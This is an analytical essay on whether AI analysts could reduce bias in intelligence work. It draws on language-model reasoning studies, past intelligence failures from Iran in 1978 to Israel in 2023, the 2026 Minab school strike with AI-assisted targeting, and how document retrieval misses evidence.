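These results come from one archive and one set of confidential prompts. The opioid cases were also widely reported, so the AI tool may have had more background knowledge of them than it would have of an obscure dispute.

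### Reading in other languages

Machine reading could help most with languages the analyst cannot read. The recall figures above do not measure this gain, because each combines all the documents in its test. Some research covers a single language, such as *NormasTCU* (2026), which evaluates how well language models judge relevance in a Brazilian Portuguese collection. But an agency with a file in several languages also needs to know whether a model finds relevant documents equally often in each.

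Suppose a file holds 70 relevant documents in English and 30 in a language the analyst cannot read. The analyst finds 90% of the English ones, or 63. A model that finds 90% of the English documents and 60% of the others would find 81. That is a clear improvement, and the assessment can now draw on documents in both languages. But an English document would still be one and a half times as likely to be found, which an overall recall figure of 81% would not show. If the two sets conflict, the assessment will lean towards the English documents.

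### Weighing what was read

A reader with the whole file can still misjudge it. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the same causal problems that 48 university students had answered in an earlier experiment. In each problem, two independent causes could produce one effect, and the models and students estimated the probability of one of the three from what was known about the others.

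They measured "explaining away", the drop in belief in one cause after the other turns out to be present. Say a flood and a leaking pipe each have a 50% chance of having happened, and each has an 80% chance of making a cellar wall damp. If the wall is damp and nothing else could have caused it, ruling out the pipe makes the flood certain, while confirming the pipe lowers the flood's probability to 55%, a difference of about 45 points. People usually adjust too little. The students' estimates differed by about 10 points, and most models' by much more. Unlike most models, the students also let news of one cause change their estimate of the other before they knew anything about the effect, although the instructions said that the causes were independent.

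Dettki and colleagues also found, less encouragingly, that most models treated the listed causes as nearly the whole story, while the students left more room for causes not listed in the problem. Allowing for other causes may explain some of the students' apparent error. If condensation, an unlisted cause, also makes the wall damp 20% of the time, the correct difference in the cellar example shrinks from 45 points to 27. The problems gave no base rates or instructions on whether to consider other causes, so no single answer was right.

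An analyst of incomplete files needs to consider causes that the file doesn't mention, as the students did. In the patrol example, the file contained six positive reports but didn't mention that an officer had forwarded only the positive ones. A model that considers only the causes in the file may be quicker to conclude that the site is active.

Long files pose another difficulty because they can contain irrelevant text. Adding such text to the problems weakened explaining away in many of the models, though asking them to reason step by step mostly restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong 2025 model, was almost unaffected.

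Those problems presented all their evidence at once, but an analyst often has a view before the next report arrives. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on 900 conversations in which facts came one at a time. Each conversation began with general rules and a claim, and after every new fact the model said whether the claim now held. In everyday terms, a conversation might start with the rule that houses on a certain street normally have dry cellars, and later reveal that the house in question is an exception. The actual test used invented words so that remembered facts could not help.

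Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias on turns where the model had just accepted the claim, comparing its accuracy when a new fact supported the claim with its accuracy when the fact defeated it. On problems about rules with exceptions, the gap for GPT-5.1 was 94 percentage points, because the model changed its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, had a gap of 67 points in its ordinary mode and less than one point when it reasoned at length first.

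Extended reasoning did not reliably eliminate the gap. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap was 67 points on the same problems, although it had almost no gap on problems about properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories. It correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. In an assessment, this would look like a report that mentions the contrary evidence but keeps its conclusion.

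Some of this may not be confirmation bias, because a model that simply repeated its last "yes" would show a gap of 100 points without favouring anything. One Gemma 4 model showed no bias until the experimenters reversed the order of the questions, and then it had a gap of 26 points. The effect on a reader is the same either way, but a fault that depends on the format of the questions may be easier to fix than a settled preference. DERELAB had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have done better, and it did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

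### Evidence that nobody collected

Suppose an agency has collected 40% of the evidence that bears on a question, and its analysts have time to read a tenth of it. They see 4% of the relevant evidence. An AI analyst that reads everything the agency collected would see 40%, or 33% if it had the 83% recall that GPT-5.4 achieved on the gaze papers. Either is a large gain, but the AI would still miss the 60% that the agency didn't collect.

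The value of reading the whole file depends on whether the 60% of relevant evidence missing from it resembles the 40% it contains. Suppose there are 100 relevant items, 50 for a hypothesis and 50 against, and each one doubles or halves the odds. The right answer is even odds. If the agency's 40 items divide evenly, an analyst who reads four at random will get a lopsided set about 60% of the time, and reading all 40 corrects the error. But if collection favoured the hypothesis, the 40 items might be 30 for and ten against. An analyst who reads a typical four, three for and one against, would then put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour, while an AI analyst that reads all 40 would put them at about a million to one.

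Because the archive was complete and an expert could sample it at random, Redgrave could discover that its reviewers had missed a third of the relevant documents. An agency cannot measure the missing 60% this way, because its archive contains none of it.

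## Past intelligence failures: absent evidence or misread evidence

After a serious intelligence failure, events often show what was missing from an agency's files. Governments then let investigators compare the secret files with what turned out to be true. Investigators and scholars have closely studied four failures: the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, India's nuclear tests of May 1998, the American estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons, and the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Cooper and Skiadas trace past surprises mainly to poor analysis rather than thin collection. If they are right, an AI analyst that read the existing files better could have helped.

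The evidence in each case falls into three groups. Agencies never collected some of it. They collected other evidence, but nobody examined it or it did not reach the people who needed it. Analysts had the rest, but they or their superiors gave it too little weight.

### Iran, 1978–79

The Shah of Iran, an American ally, lost power early in 1979 to a revolution led by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. On 27 September 1978, a CIA team had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the opposition was substantial but divided, and that martial law had greatly improved the situation. An internal CIA memorandum describes that briefing and concedes that the intelligence agencies did not consider until late November that the Shah might fall. Even then, they thought a military government was more likely to replace him than a radical religious one. Takeyh recounts that the CIA's director, Stansfield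 Turner, later admitted that they had not forecast how "a 78-year-old cleric who had been in exile for 15 years" would unite the opposition.

Washington knew little about the Shah of Iran's opponents shortly before they overthrew him. MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took* describes a meeting in late October 1978 at which Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, asked the CIA who these opponents were and what they wanted. The request leaves unclear whether nobody had collected this information or somebody had and it never reached the White House. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group at George Washington University, notes that arms talks with the Soviet Union, the Middle East peace process and the Horn of Africa all seemed more pressing than Iran until very late. This was partly because Washington had believed for years that the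 Shah could manage alone.

That belief also affected how analysts read the evidence they had. Robert Jervis, a political scientist then consulting for the CIA, wrote most of the agency's 186-page post-mortem in spring 1979 and returned to the case in a 2010 book, *Why Intelligence Fails*. He argued that analysts expected the Shah to crack down if the protests became truly dangerous. When the Shah held back, they concluded that the danger was modest. Analysts who reason this way get no clear sign that they are wrong until it is too late to be useful.

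Robert Bowie, who commissioned the post-mortem, had also led the September briefing. Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023) write in *The Future of Intelligence* that he wanted lessons for future analysts. *Policy Perception and Misperception*, by contrast, describes a letter of 11 November in which Carter complained about the quality of intelligence, implying that intelligence and not policy was to blame. Intelligence and policy are difficult to separate here, because a government that trusts an ally has little reason to pay for a close study of the ally's opponents. The mistaken belief therefore probably helped to create the gap in collection.

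### India, May 1998

In late 1995, American satellites spotted India preparing a nuclear test at its Pokharan site. American diplomats protested, and many observers credit them with persuading India to call it off. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) adds that the protest may have taught the Indians what the satellites could see. In 1998 they took great care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect, and apparently only a small circle of officials and ministers knew of the plan. American agencies checked the site regularly but not constantly, and the tests on 11 May surprised them.

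India hid its test preparations because of what they would show, so the evidence was missing not at random, in Rubin's sense. A satellite picture of Pokharan that showed no preparations was therefore weaker evidence that no test was coming in 1998 than in 1995. An analyst who knew only how often the satellites passed over would have overestimated the coverage.

The agencies also had evidence that no one had looked at. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, told reporters that no one had ever seen "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor", because the agencies could collect more imagery than they could examine. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. For the review, Jeremiah had ten analysts spend about five days rereading everything they could find on the test sites, and they could begin to piece together signs that something might be going on.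 But these analysts already knew there had been a test. Jeremiah pointed out that there had been activity at the site on and off for years, which made it hard to see that the last few days were different.

The plainest clue was the public election manifesto of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which took office in March 1998 and had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". According to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), a CIA paper of 13 April on the new government's prospects barely discussed the nuclear question and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. Indian leaders had told American officials that they would review their security policy before doing anything hasty. Jeremiah concluded that analysts and policymakers had expected the BJP to treat its manifesto as Western politicians often treat theirs, as a set of promises it need not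 keep.

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, states that "these assessments were all wrong." After the invasion, inspectors found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

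US intelligence collection on Iraq's weapons programmes was poor. The CIA had no human source reporting on them from inside the country after United Nations inspectors left in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* explains that the agencies relied instead on defectors and foreign intelligence services. Better spying might not have resolved the uncertainty, though. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of the decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons stocks, and the WMD Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them.

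Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that he even influenced assessments of subjects on which he claimed no inside knowledge. The way analysts and their managers presented evidence made this dependence on one source hard to see. The WMD Commission found that the short articles on Iraq the President received morning after morning seemed to confirm one another even when every report came from the same source. Analysts also built new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, which Senate investigators called layering.

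Suppose one report from a source triples the odds that a weapons programme exists. If the odds were even to begin with, five articles repeating that report justify odds of only 3 to 1. A reader who takes them for five independent reports will arrive at 3⁵, or 243 to 1.

In November 1990, analysts had not detected a coordinated Iraqi nuclear programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that the programme was much larger than any intelligence service had thought. Their mistake was over-closure, which means answering "no" after an incomplete search finds nothing. By 2002 they had overcorrected. They wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them.

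Concealment is a good reason to give less weight to an empty search, but it can't turn the search into evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose a country with a hidden programme fools a search 70% of the time, while a search of a country without one always comes up empty. Each empty search then multiplies the odds of a programme by 0.7, so ten independent searches reduce even odds to about 35 to 1 against. If the same trick works against every search, the analyst learns little more from ten empty searches than from one, and if the trick never fails, the analyst learns nothing from any of them.

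The October 2002 estimate did mention gaps in its evidence, but the analysts had already assumed what the gaps contained. The estimate said they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because of Iraqi deception, a judgment that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) uses as a heading. It also said they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, and then put it at 100 to 500 tons. A neutral warning about the gaps would have said that there might be nothing in them.

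Analysts also discounted evidence they already had. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies believed they were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and some called Iraq's claim that they were for rockets a cover story.

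Warnings about sources also failed to reach the people using them. Serious doubts about Curveball surfaced inside the agencies after the October estimate, but nobody passed them to Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the United Nations. The speech also used information from another source, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year before. The WMD Commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq become a presumption and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, though it did not blame them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's history.

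### Israel, 7 October 2023

Hamas killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251 in its 7 October attack, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Geist Pinfold, 2025). Israeli intelligence had held the attack plan for more than a year. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), which draws largely on press reports, describes a 40-page document that the army code-named Jericho Wall. The plan called for an attack on a Sabbath or Jewish holiday, with drones disabling cameras and communications before fighters moved on villages and bases. The attack followed the plan almost exactly and came on a day that was both a Sabbath and a holiday.

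Officers briefed the heads of military intelligence and of the army's Southern Command on the Hamas plan, known as Jericho Wall, in May 2022. In late September or early October 2023, V, a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, warned senior intelligence officers by e-mail that Hamas had practised the plan and had forces ready to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Jones and Geist Pinfold, senior officers regarded the plan as aspirational and explained the training exercises that border observers kept reporting as a way to maintain Hamas fighters' skills and morale.

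The army also lacked a great deal of evidence. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes the army's own inquiry into that night, which found that Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders for years and, as a deliberate policy, did not actively monitor lower-ranking commanders. Hamas told dozens of operatives about the attack at first, then hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight. The investigators wrote that the army had been "deaf and blind" throughout.

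The two failures made each other worse. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had a source in Gaza who warned of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Its managers overestimated Israel's coverage and did not pass the report up, reasoning that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence". Waiting would have been sensible if Israel had been listening to the people who would carry out the attack, but much of the confirmation would have had to come from commanders and fighters whom Unit 8200 was not monitoring.

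Friday protests had made the border violent all summer, but 6 October was so calm that a duty intelligence officer had "nothing to write" in the daily report. Commanders found this reassuring. Five warning signs did come in that night, including the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards in Gaza, but officers found an explanation for each. Few people saw all five. The army kept the signs from soldiers and some commanders to protect its sources, and gave even senior officers only some of the information. The inquiry concluded that a single authority with all the information would probably have raised an alert.

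It is still unclear whether senior Israeli officers discounted one important report or never received it. Weeks before the attack, the report, by Unit 8200, described Hamas drills for raiding Israeli bases and villages and taking 200 to 250 hostages. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) gives two accounts of what happened next. Junior officials in the unit claim that they flagged the report and that senior officers ignored it, while army sources claim that the unit never sent it to the highest-ranking officials.

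Hanauer and Connell, who wrote while the army's inquiries were still under way, conclude that 7 October was not a systemic failure of collection, but the army's inquiry points to a fundamental one. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Israel had enough evidence to show that Hamas had a plan and was practising it, but lacked the evidence to show when Hamas would carry it out.

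The table gives the main examples from each case.

| Case | Never collected | Not examined or not passed on | In the file but discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Probably much about the Shah's opponents | Unclear | Signs that the Shah was losing control |
| India | Preparations hidden from satellites | Satellite pictures nobody had time to study | The BJP's manifesto |
| Iraq | Reports from inside the weapons programmes | Doubts about Curveball; the discrediting of another source | The match between the tubes and known rockets |
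| Israel | Communications of lower-ranking commanders | Shin Bet's source report; some of the signs on the night | Jericho Wall; Sergeant V's warnings |

### What an AI analyst might have concluded

Nobody can rerun these events with an AI analyst in the room, so what follows is reasoning and not a finding.

Given the Iraq file in 2002, an AI analyst would probably have concluded that Iraq had banned weapons, because most of the reports and Iraq's history pointed that way. But it might have been less confident than the human analysts. It could have counted how many reports on mobile laboratories came from Curveball, checked every source against those already discredited, and compared the tubes with Iraq's 1996 declaration. A machine should do this tedious cross-checking well if its file contains the records. It is less certain that it would have acted on the result. In the tests by Sadhu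 and colleagues, GPT-5-mini usually identified that a fact weakened a claim but kept the claim anyway, much as the analysts did with the tubes.

The gain is clearer in India's case, because a machine could have gone through the pictures that analysts never examined. It might still have been wrong about the politics. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the 1998 election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by going openly nuclear, and a model trained on published commentary would probably have reproduced that view. In Iran's case, a machine could have read more about a country that Washington considered a low priority, without taking up much of analysts' time. But if the file consisted largely of what officials thought worth reporting, and those officials trusted the Shah, the system's conclusions would have reflected their confidence in him.

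An AI analyst could have helped most in Israel in 2023. A system with access to Jericho Wall, V's e-mail, the observers' reports, the report on raid training and the five signs could have put them on one page within minutes. But the rules that kept warnings from senior officers to protect sources might well have kept them from the system too. If the army had trained the system on its own finished assessments, it would also have learned their mistaken conclusion that Hamas was deterred. And the page would have gone to some of the people who had already known of Jericho Wall for a year.

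An AI analyst would have been most useful for evidence that an agency held but that nobody had examined or put together. Where analysts had discounted evidence, it could have kept pointing out the contradiction, though people might still not have acted on it. Where nobody had collected the evidence, it could at best have warned that the coverage left out lower-ranking commanders. Somebody would have had to tell it about that gap, because an archive of intercepts doesn't show which telephones weren't tapped.

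A proper test would require giving a model the original file without the outcome, but any current model has learned from its training data that Iraq had no stockpiles. The Senate committee's staff also knew the outcome, and tried to disregard post-war discoveries until they had finished with the pre-war material. A researcher could disguise names and places, but the model might still recognise the case. Training a model only on text from before October 2002 would hide the outcome more reliably, but would be much more expensive.

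The researcher would also have to decide what belongs in the file. In June 2003 the agencies gave the Senate committee about 15,000 pages of assessments and the source reports behind them. In late October the staff asked for any intelligence they had not yet received that contradicted the assessments. The agencies delivered it a month later, and in the meantime they found six more volumes that supported their conclusions. An AI analyst that read only the first delivery would have started from a file that the agencies had organised around their own estimate.

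### The cases nobody investigates

All four cases are on record because something went badly wrong. Governments seldom hold inquiries when analysts dismiss a warning and nothing happens. Anyone who studies only failures will find ignored warnings in nearly all of them, but can't tell from this how often ignoring a warning leads to failure. This selection bias affects everyone who draws lessons from these inquiries.

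The Israeli officers explained away the five signs mainly because similar things had happened before without an attack. As an invented example, suppose such signs appear on ten harmless nights a year, and that a real attack comes once in 20 years and always produces them. Over 20 years, an officer who explains the signs away will be right on 200 nights out of 201, so the chance of an attack on any such night is about 0.5%. That officer may still be wrong to do nothing, because a moderate increase in readiness does little harm compared with a massacre. The inquiry found that the army could have increased readiness without exposing its sources. The real officers also had Jericho Wall, which should have raised their estimate of the chance of an attack.

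This selection of cases also leaves out successes. American diplomats confronted India over its 1995 preparations for a nuclear test, and no test took place. If the Israeli army had raised its alert on 6 October and Hamas had called off the attack, some people would have counted V's warning as another false alarm. As Time's *No Holds Barred* notes, the commission that condemned American agencies' estimate on Iraq also praised their discovery of Libya's nuclear programme, which came within a few years of that estimate.

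Intelligence agencies can succeed even when leaders keep a decision secret, as American agencies did before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. From late 2021 American officials warned allies, and later the public, that Russia was preparing a large attack. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and the invasion began six days later. Putin had reportedly kept the decision within a small circle, as India's leaders had before their 1998 nuclear tests, and many Russian soldiers did not know they were going to war.

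French intelligence saw the same build-up and reached a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the French services had thought Russia would not choose to invade because its losses would be too great. This resembles the error about India, where analysts could not believe that a government would so damage its own interests. Judgment alone may not explain why the French and Americans disagreed, since the Americans had evidence of Russian plans that they did not fully share. But everyone could see the troops around Ukraine, and some experienced analysts still explained them as a bluff.

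The American success was also partial. The same officials who read Russia's intentions correctly overestimated its army, underestimated Ukraine's resistance and expected Kyiv to fall within days. A researcher could justify including the case in a study of failures as easily as in a study of successes.

### Support for each view of AI

These cases give limited support to the argument that AI would reduce selection bias by reading more. The unread satellite pictures of 1998 are the kind of evidence the argument is about, and the scattered signs of 6 October are close to it. Cooper and Skiadas are right that agencies often held more evidence than they used. However, people had read several of the most important items and rejected them. More reading would have done little to prevent that, and in Iraq it could have increased confidence if the extra reports came from Curveball.

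These cases only indirectly support the view that AI moves bias to less visible places, since people, not language models, wrote the assessments. Still, the layering in the Iraq assessments is what one would expect if one AI system summarised another's summaries and dropped the caveats each time. Jones and Geist Pinfold suggest that Israel's reliance on technical collection, including AI used by Unit 8200, gave it the impression that it could see everything and led it to use human sources less. If so, the technology affected the choice of evidence long before any analyst started writing. Their account doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of cameras, sensors and intercepts.

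The cases best fit the third view, that results depend on what a system records and rewards. Analysts working on Iraq needed a record of how many sources their reports relied on, and Shin Bet's managers needed to know whom Unit 8200 was not monitoring. Simple statements of coverage could have given them this information. Under the American analytic standards adopted after the Iraq failure, analysts are expected to be more open about such gaps.

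Intelligence agencies can identify a gap in their evidence and still fail to close it. In early 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that India could prepare an underground nuclear test without American agencies noticing, because those agencies had given the subject a fairly low priority. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* published that report. The priority stayed low, and in the 20 months before India's first test, in May 1974, analysts wrote less about the programme than they had before.

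## The 2026 Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. American target data still listed the building as part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The US military was using AI to suggest targets in this campaign, but nobody has established that AI selected this one.

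Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. According to Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in wars, the prosecutor of Minab County in April announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, replacing an earlier figure of 168. Airwars has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182. That total may count some people twice, because 168 was once the figure for everyone killed. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July, senators put the reported total at 175 or more, including about 120 children.

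Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. A general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly submitted findings in April. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Centcom had held on to the findings and let only a handful of officials see what service members had told the investigators. Commanders had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reported on the internal findings, but the Pentagon had published nothing. The anonymous officials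 choose what to tell reporters, and some may work for organisations that share the blame.

### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), reports that over the next three years a fence went up between them, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and says a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website.

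In May, a US commander still described the school as standing on an active cruise missile base, which he said made the investigation "complex" (Stewart and Zengerle 2026, Reuters). Experts told the Post that a school is not a legitimate target just because it is next to a military compound, or even inside one.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the official list of targets, a database of thousands of places. Each place has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry up to date. One of the Post's sources thought the organisation responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff.

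The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it in a different digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this tool had no link to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder also cites The New York Times as reporting that the imagery in use was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, several years after the fence went up. Old pictures would then explain only part of the failure, because comparing them with earlier ones could still have revealed the change.

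This evidence was lost in storage. Anyone who opened the database entry saw the old label and no sign that a colleague had questioned it.

DIA data with that label went to Centcom. Officers there reportedly used it to create the strike coordinates without checking that it was current, according to Just Security. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review relying on the same data would not have revealed the mistake.

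Accounts of the label differ. One person told the Post that the US had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The military may therefore have confused two buildings in addition to using old data.

A target list is also likely to include former military buildings more often than it misses current ones. As war approaches, analysts search for military sites to add, and the Post reports that they added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. They have much less reason to look for base buildings that have become schools, and those entries stay on the list until somebody removes them. If, for example, one listed building in 500 changes to civilian use each year and nobody removes any of them, about 2% of the entries on a ten-year-old list will be civilian buildings listed as military ones.

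### The old database and the warnings

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The effects had already appeared in Syria in the mid-2010s, when target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

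MARS might not have saved the school. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and a new database would also have missed the 2019 note unless somebody linked it to the tool that held the note. Even with that link, a person or program would have had to match the note to the right building and either change the label or ask a person to decide.

According to The New Arab's account of a July CNN report, the military's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". CNN's sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Analysts had been unable to update all of the information before the attack began.

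If this is right, commanders went ahead despite system alerts that nobody had checked certain entries for years. But an alert about an entry's age doesn't show what has changed. On a list full of old entries, it might appear beside a large share of the targets, most of them still military. The 2019 note, by contrast, concerned one building. The published accounts don't make clear whether anyone saw an alert about the school itself or only a general warning that much of the list was old.

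Commanders can also order target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that nobody has confirmed whether Centcom used it here, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. American doctrine, as Just Security describes it, requires current data and does not let officers simply accept an inherited label, yet vetting, one of the main checks that could supply that data, is optional.

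### What Maven did in the campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data on a single dashboard. The version the US military used in Iran included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Post reports that during planning Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. According to The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the language model had the narrower job of quickly scanning and summarising documents. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

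None of this shows that Maven or Claude picked the school. The US had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post, "If it wasn't already on a target list, I would be surprised." Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled those lists from satellite pictures and other intelligence. They say the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that people would have chosen in advance. The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officials also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

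The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* partly conflicts with this. It calls AI's role in the strike unclear but places the school on an "AI-generated target list". Both descriptions could be true if Maven took an old entry from the DIA's data and included it among its own suggestions. Just Security raises this possibility and argues that, in that case, AI would not have created the error but might have passed it on "with a false aura of analytical confidence". A new list with a ranking and exact coordinates can look recently checked even if all its labels are old.

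On present evidence, the error began in the database. It is still unclear whether Maven repeated it. Records of who or what first proposed the target, and of what reviewers saw beside it on the screen, could settle this. Centcom presumably has these records but has not released them.

### Less time to question each entry

AI could have contributed to the strike by speeding up the campaign, even if it did not select the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that people still make the final decisions. By 11 March, Centcom had hit 5,500 targets. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that, at this speed and scale, older targets may not have been rechecked. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more generally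 that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 2% of entries are outdated, as in the ten-year-old list above, and that a proper check takes two and a half hours and always catches an outdated entry. Reviewers with a total of 500 hours can check 200 entries. If planners propose 200 targets, the reviewers will catch all four outdated entries. If AI helps the planners propose 1,000, the reviewers can still check only 200 and will miss about 16 of the 20 outdated entries. The AI makes no mistakes in this example, but more errors get through because it speeds up the proposals without speeding up the checking.

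It is hard to tell how much of this happened in Iran. The military sent more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, so the time for checking was not fixed. Commanders also decided how many targets to strike on the first day and, according to CNN, chose to go ahead despite the alerts. They could have struck fewer targets and used the time AI saved to recheck each one. Old data can also do harm without AI. The US reportedly relied on an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

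### A check against public maps

Some argue the opposite, that more automation could have saved the school. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this error, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite imagery could have exposed it. Iranian business listings included the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Just Security says public mapping data already showed the building's civilian use, though it does not name Google Maps.

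Suppose software runs such a check on the 1,000 targets in the example. It finds 15 of the 20 bad entries, missing the rest because some schools are not on public maps. It also flags 5% of the 980 good ones, or 49, perhaps because a clinic or shop stands close by. Reviewers need 160 hours to examine these 64 conflicts, and can use the other 340 hours to check entries that the software did not flag. Four or five bad entries get through instead of 16.

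An alert of this kind would also have given commanders more information than the one they reportedly bypassed. A warning that an entry is ten years old could apply to much of the list, while a warning that a public map shows a school at the site concerns one building and gives a reason to check it. Commanders in a hurry could still have ignored it.

The military already had software that compares satellite pictures to find changes. But Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally request this comparison only after noticing something odd, and military experts did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab. A reviewer with an old label and only the new picture would have had little reason to be suspicious. If the comparison had been run on every target, no one would have needed to suspect a change first.

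A language model could have done some of this work with access to the public internet or to the tool that held the 2019 note. With only the database entry, it would have had the same file as the officers at Centcom. Someone would also have had to ask it to look for reasons not to strike, which is a different task from suggesting and ranking targets.

Public maps can also be wrong, sometimes on purpose. An army that knew about the check could mark its bases as schools to protect them, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look rather than remove a target automatically. At Minab, a closer look would have found the fence, the separate entrances and the painted playground.

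## What retrieval leaves out

The 2019 note about the Minab school was stored outside the military's target database, so no search of that database could have found it. An AI analyst can also miss a document in an archive it is free to search, even when its question is sensible, because the search returns ten others instead. A single miss may be bad luck, but a search can also repeatedly miss the same kinds of document.

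### How a search picks passages

Suppose the couple's AI analyst has 3,000 pages about the house and its street, and searches them for signs that the cellar has flooded. Before the search, a program cuts every document into passages. Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), for example, cut reports of clinical trials into passages of fixed length in *Beyond Topical Similarity*. A cut can separate evidence from the words that explain it. If the surveyor wrote "historic water ingress, north wall" under the heading "Cellar", and the cut falls between them, the passage about water may not mention a cellar. Long reports with headings and tables probably lose more evidence this way than short notes that name their subject in every sentence.

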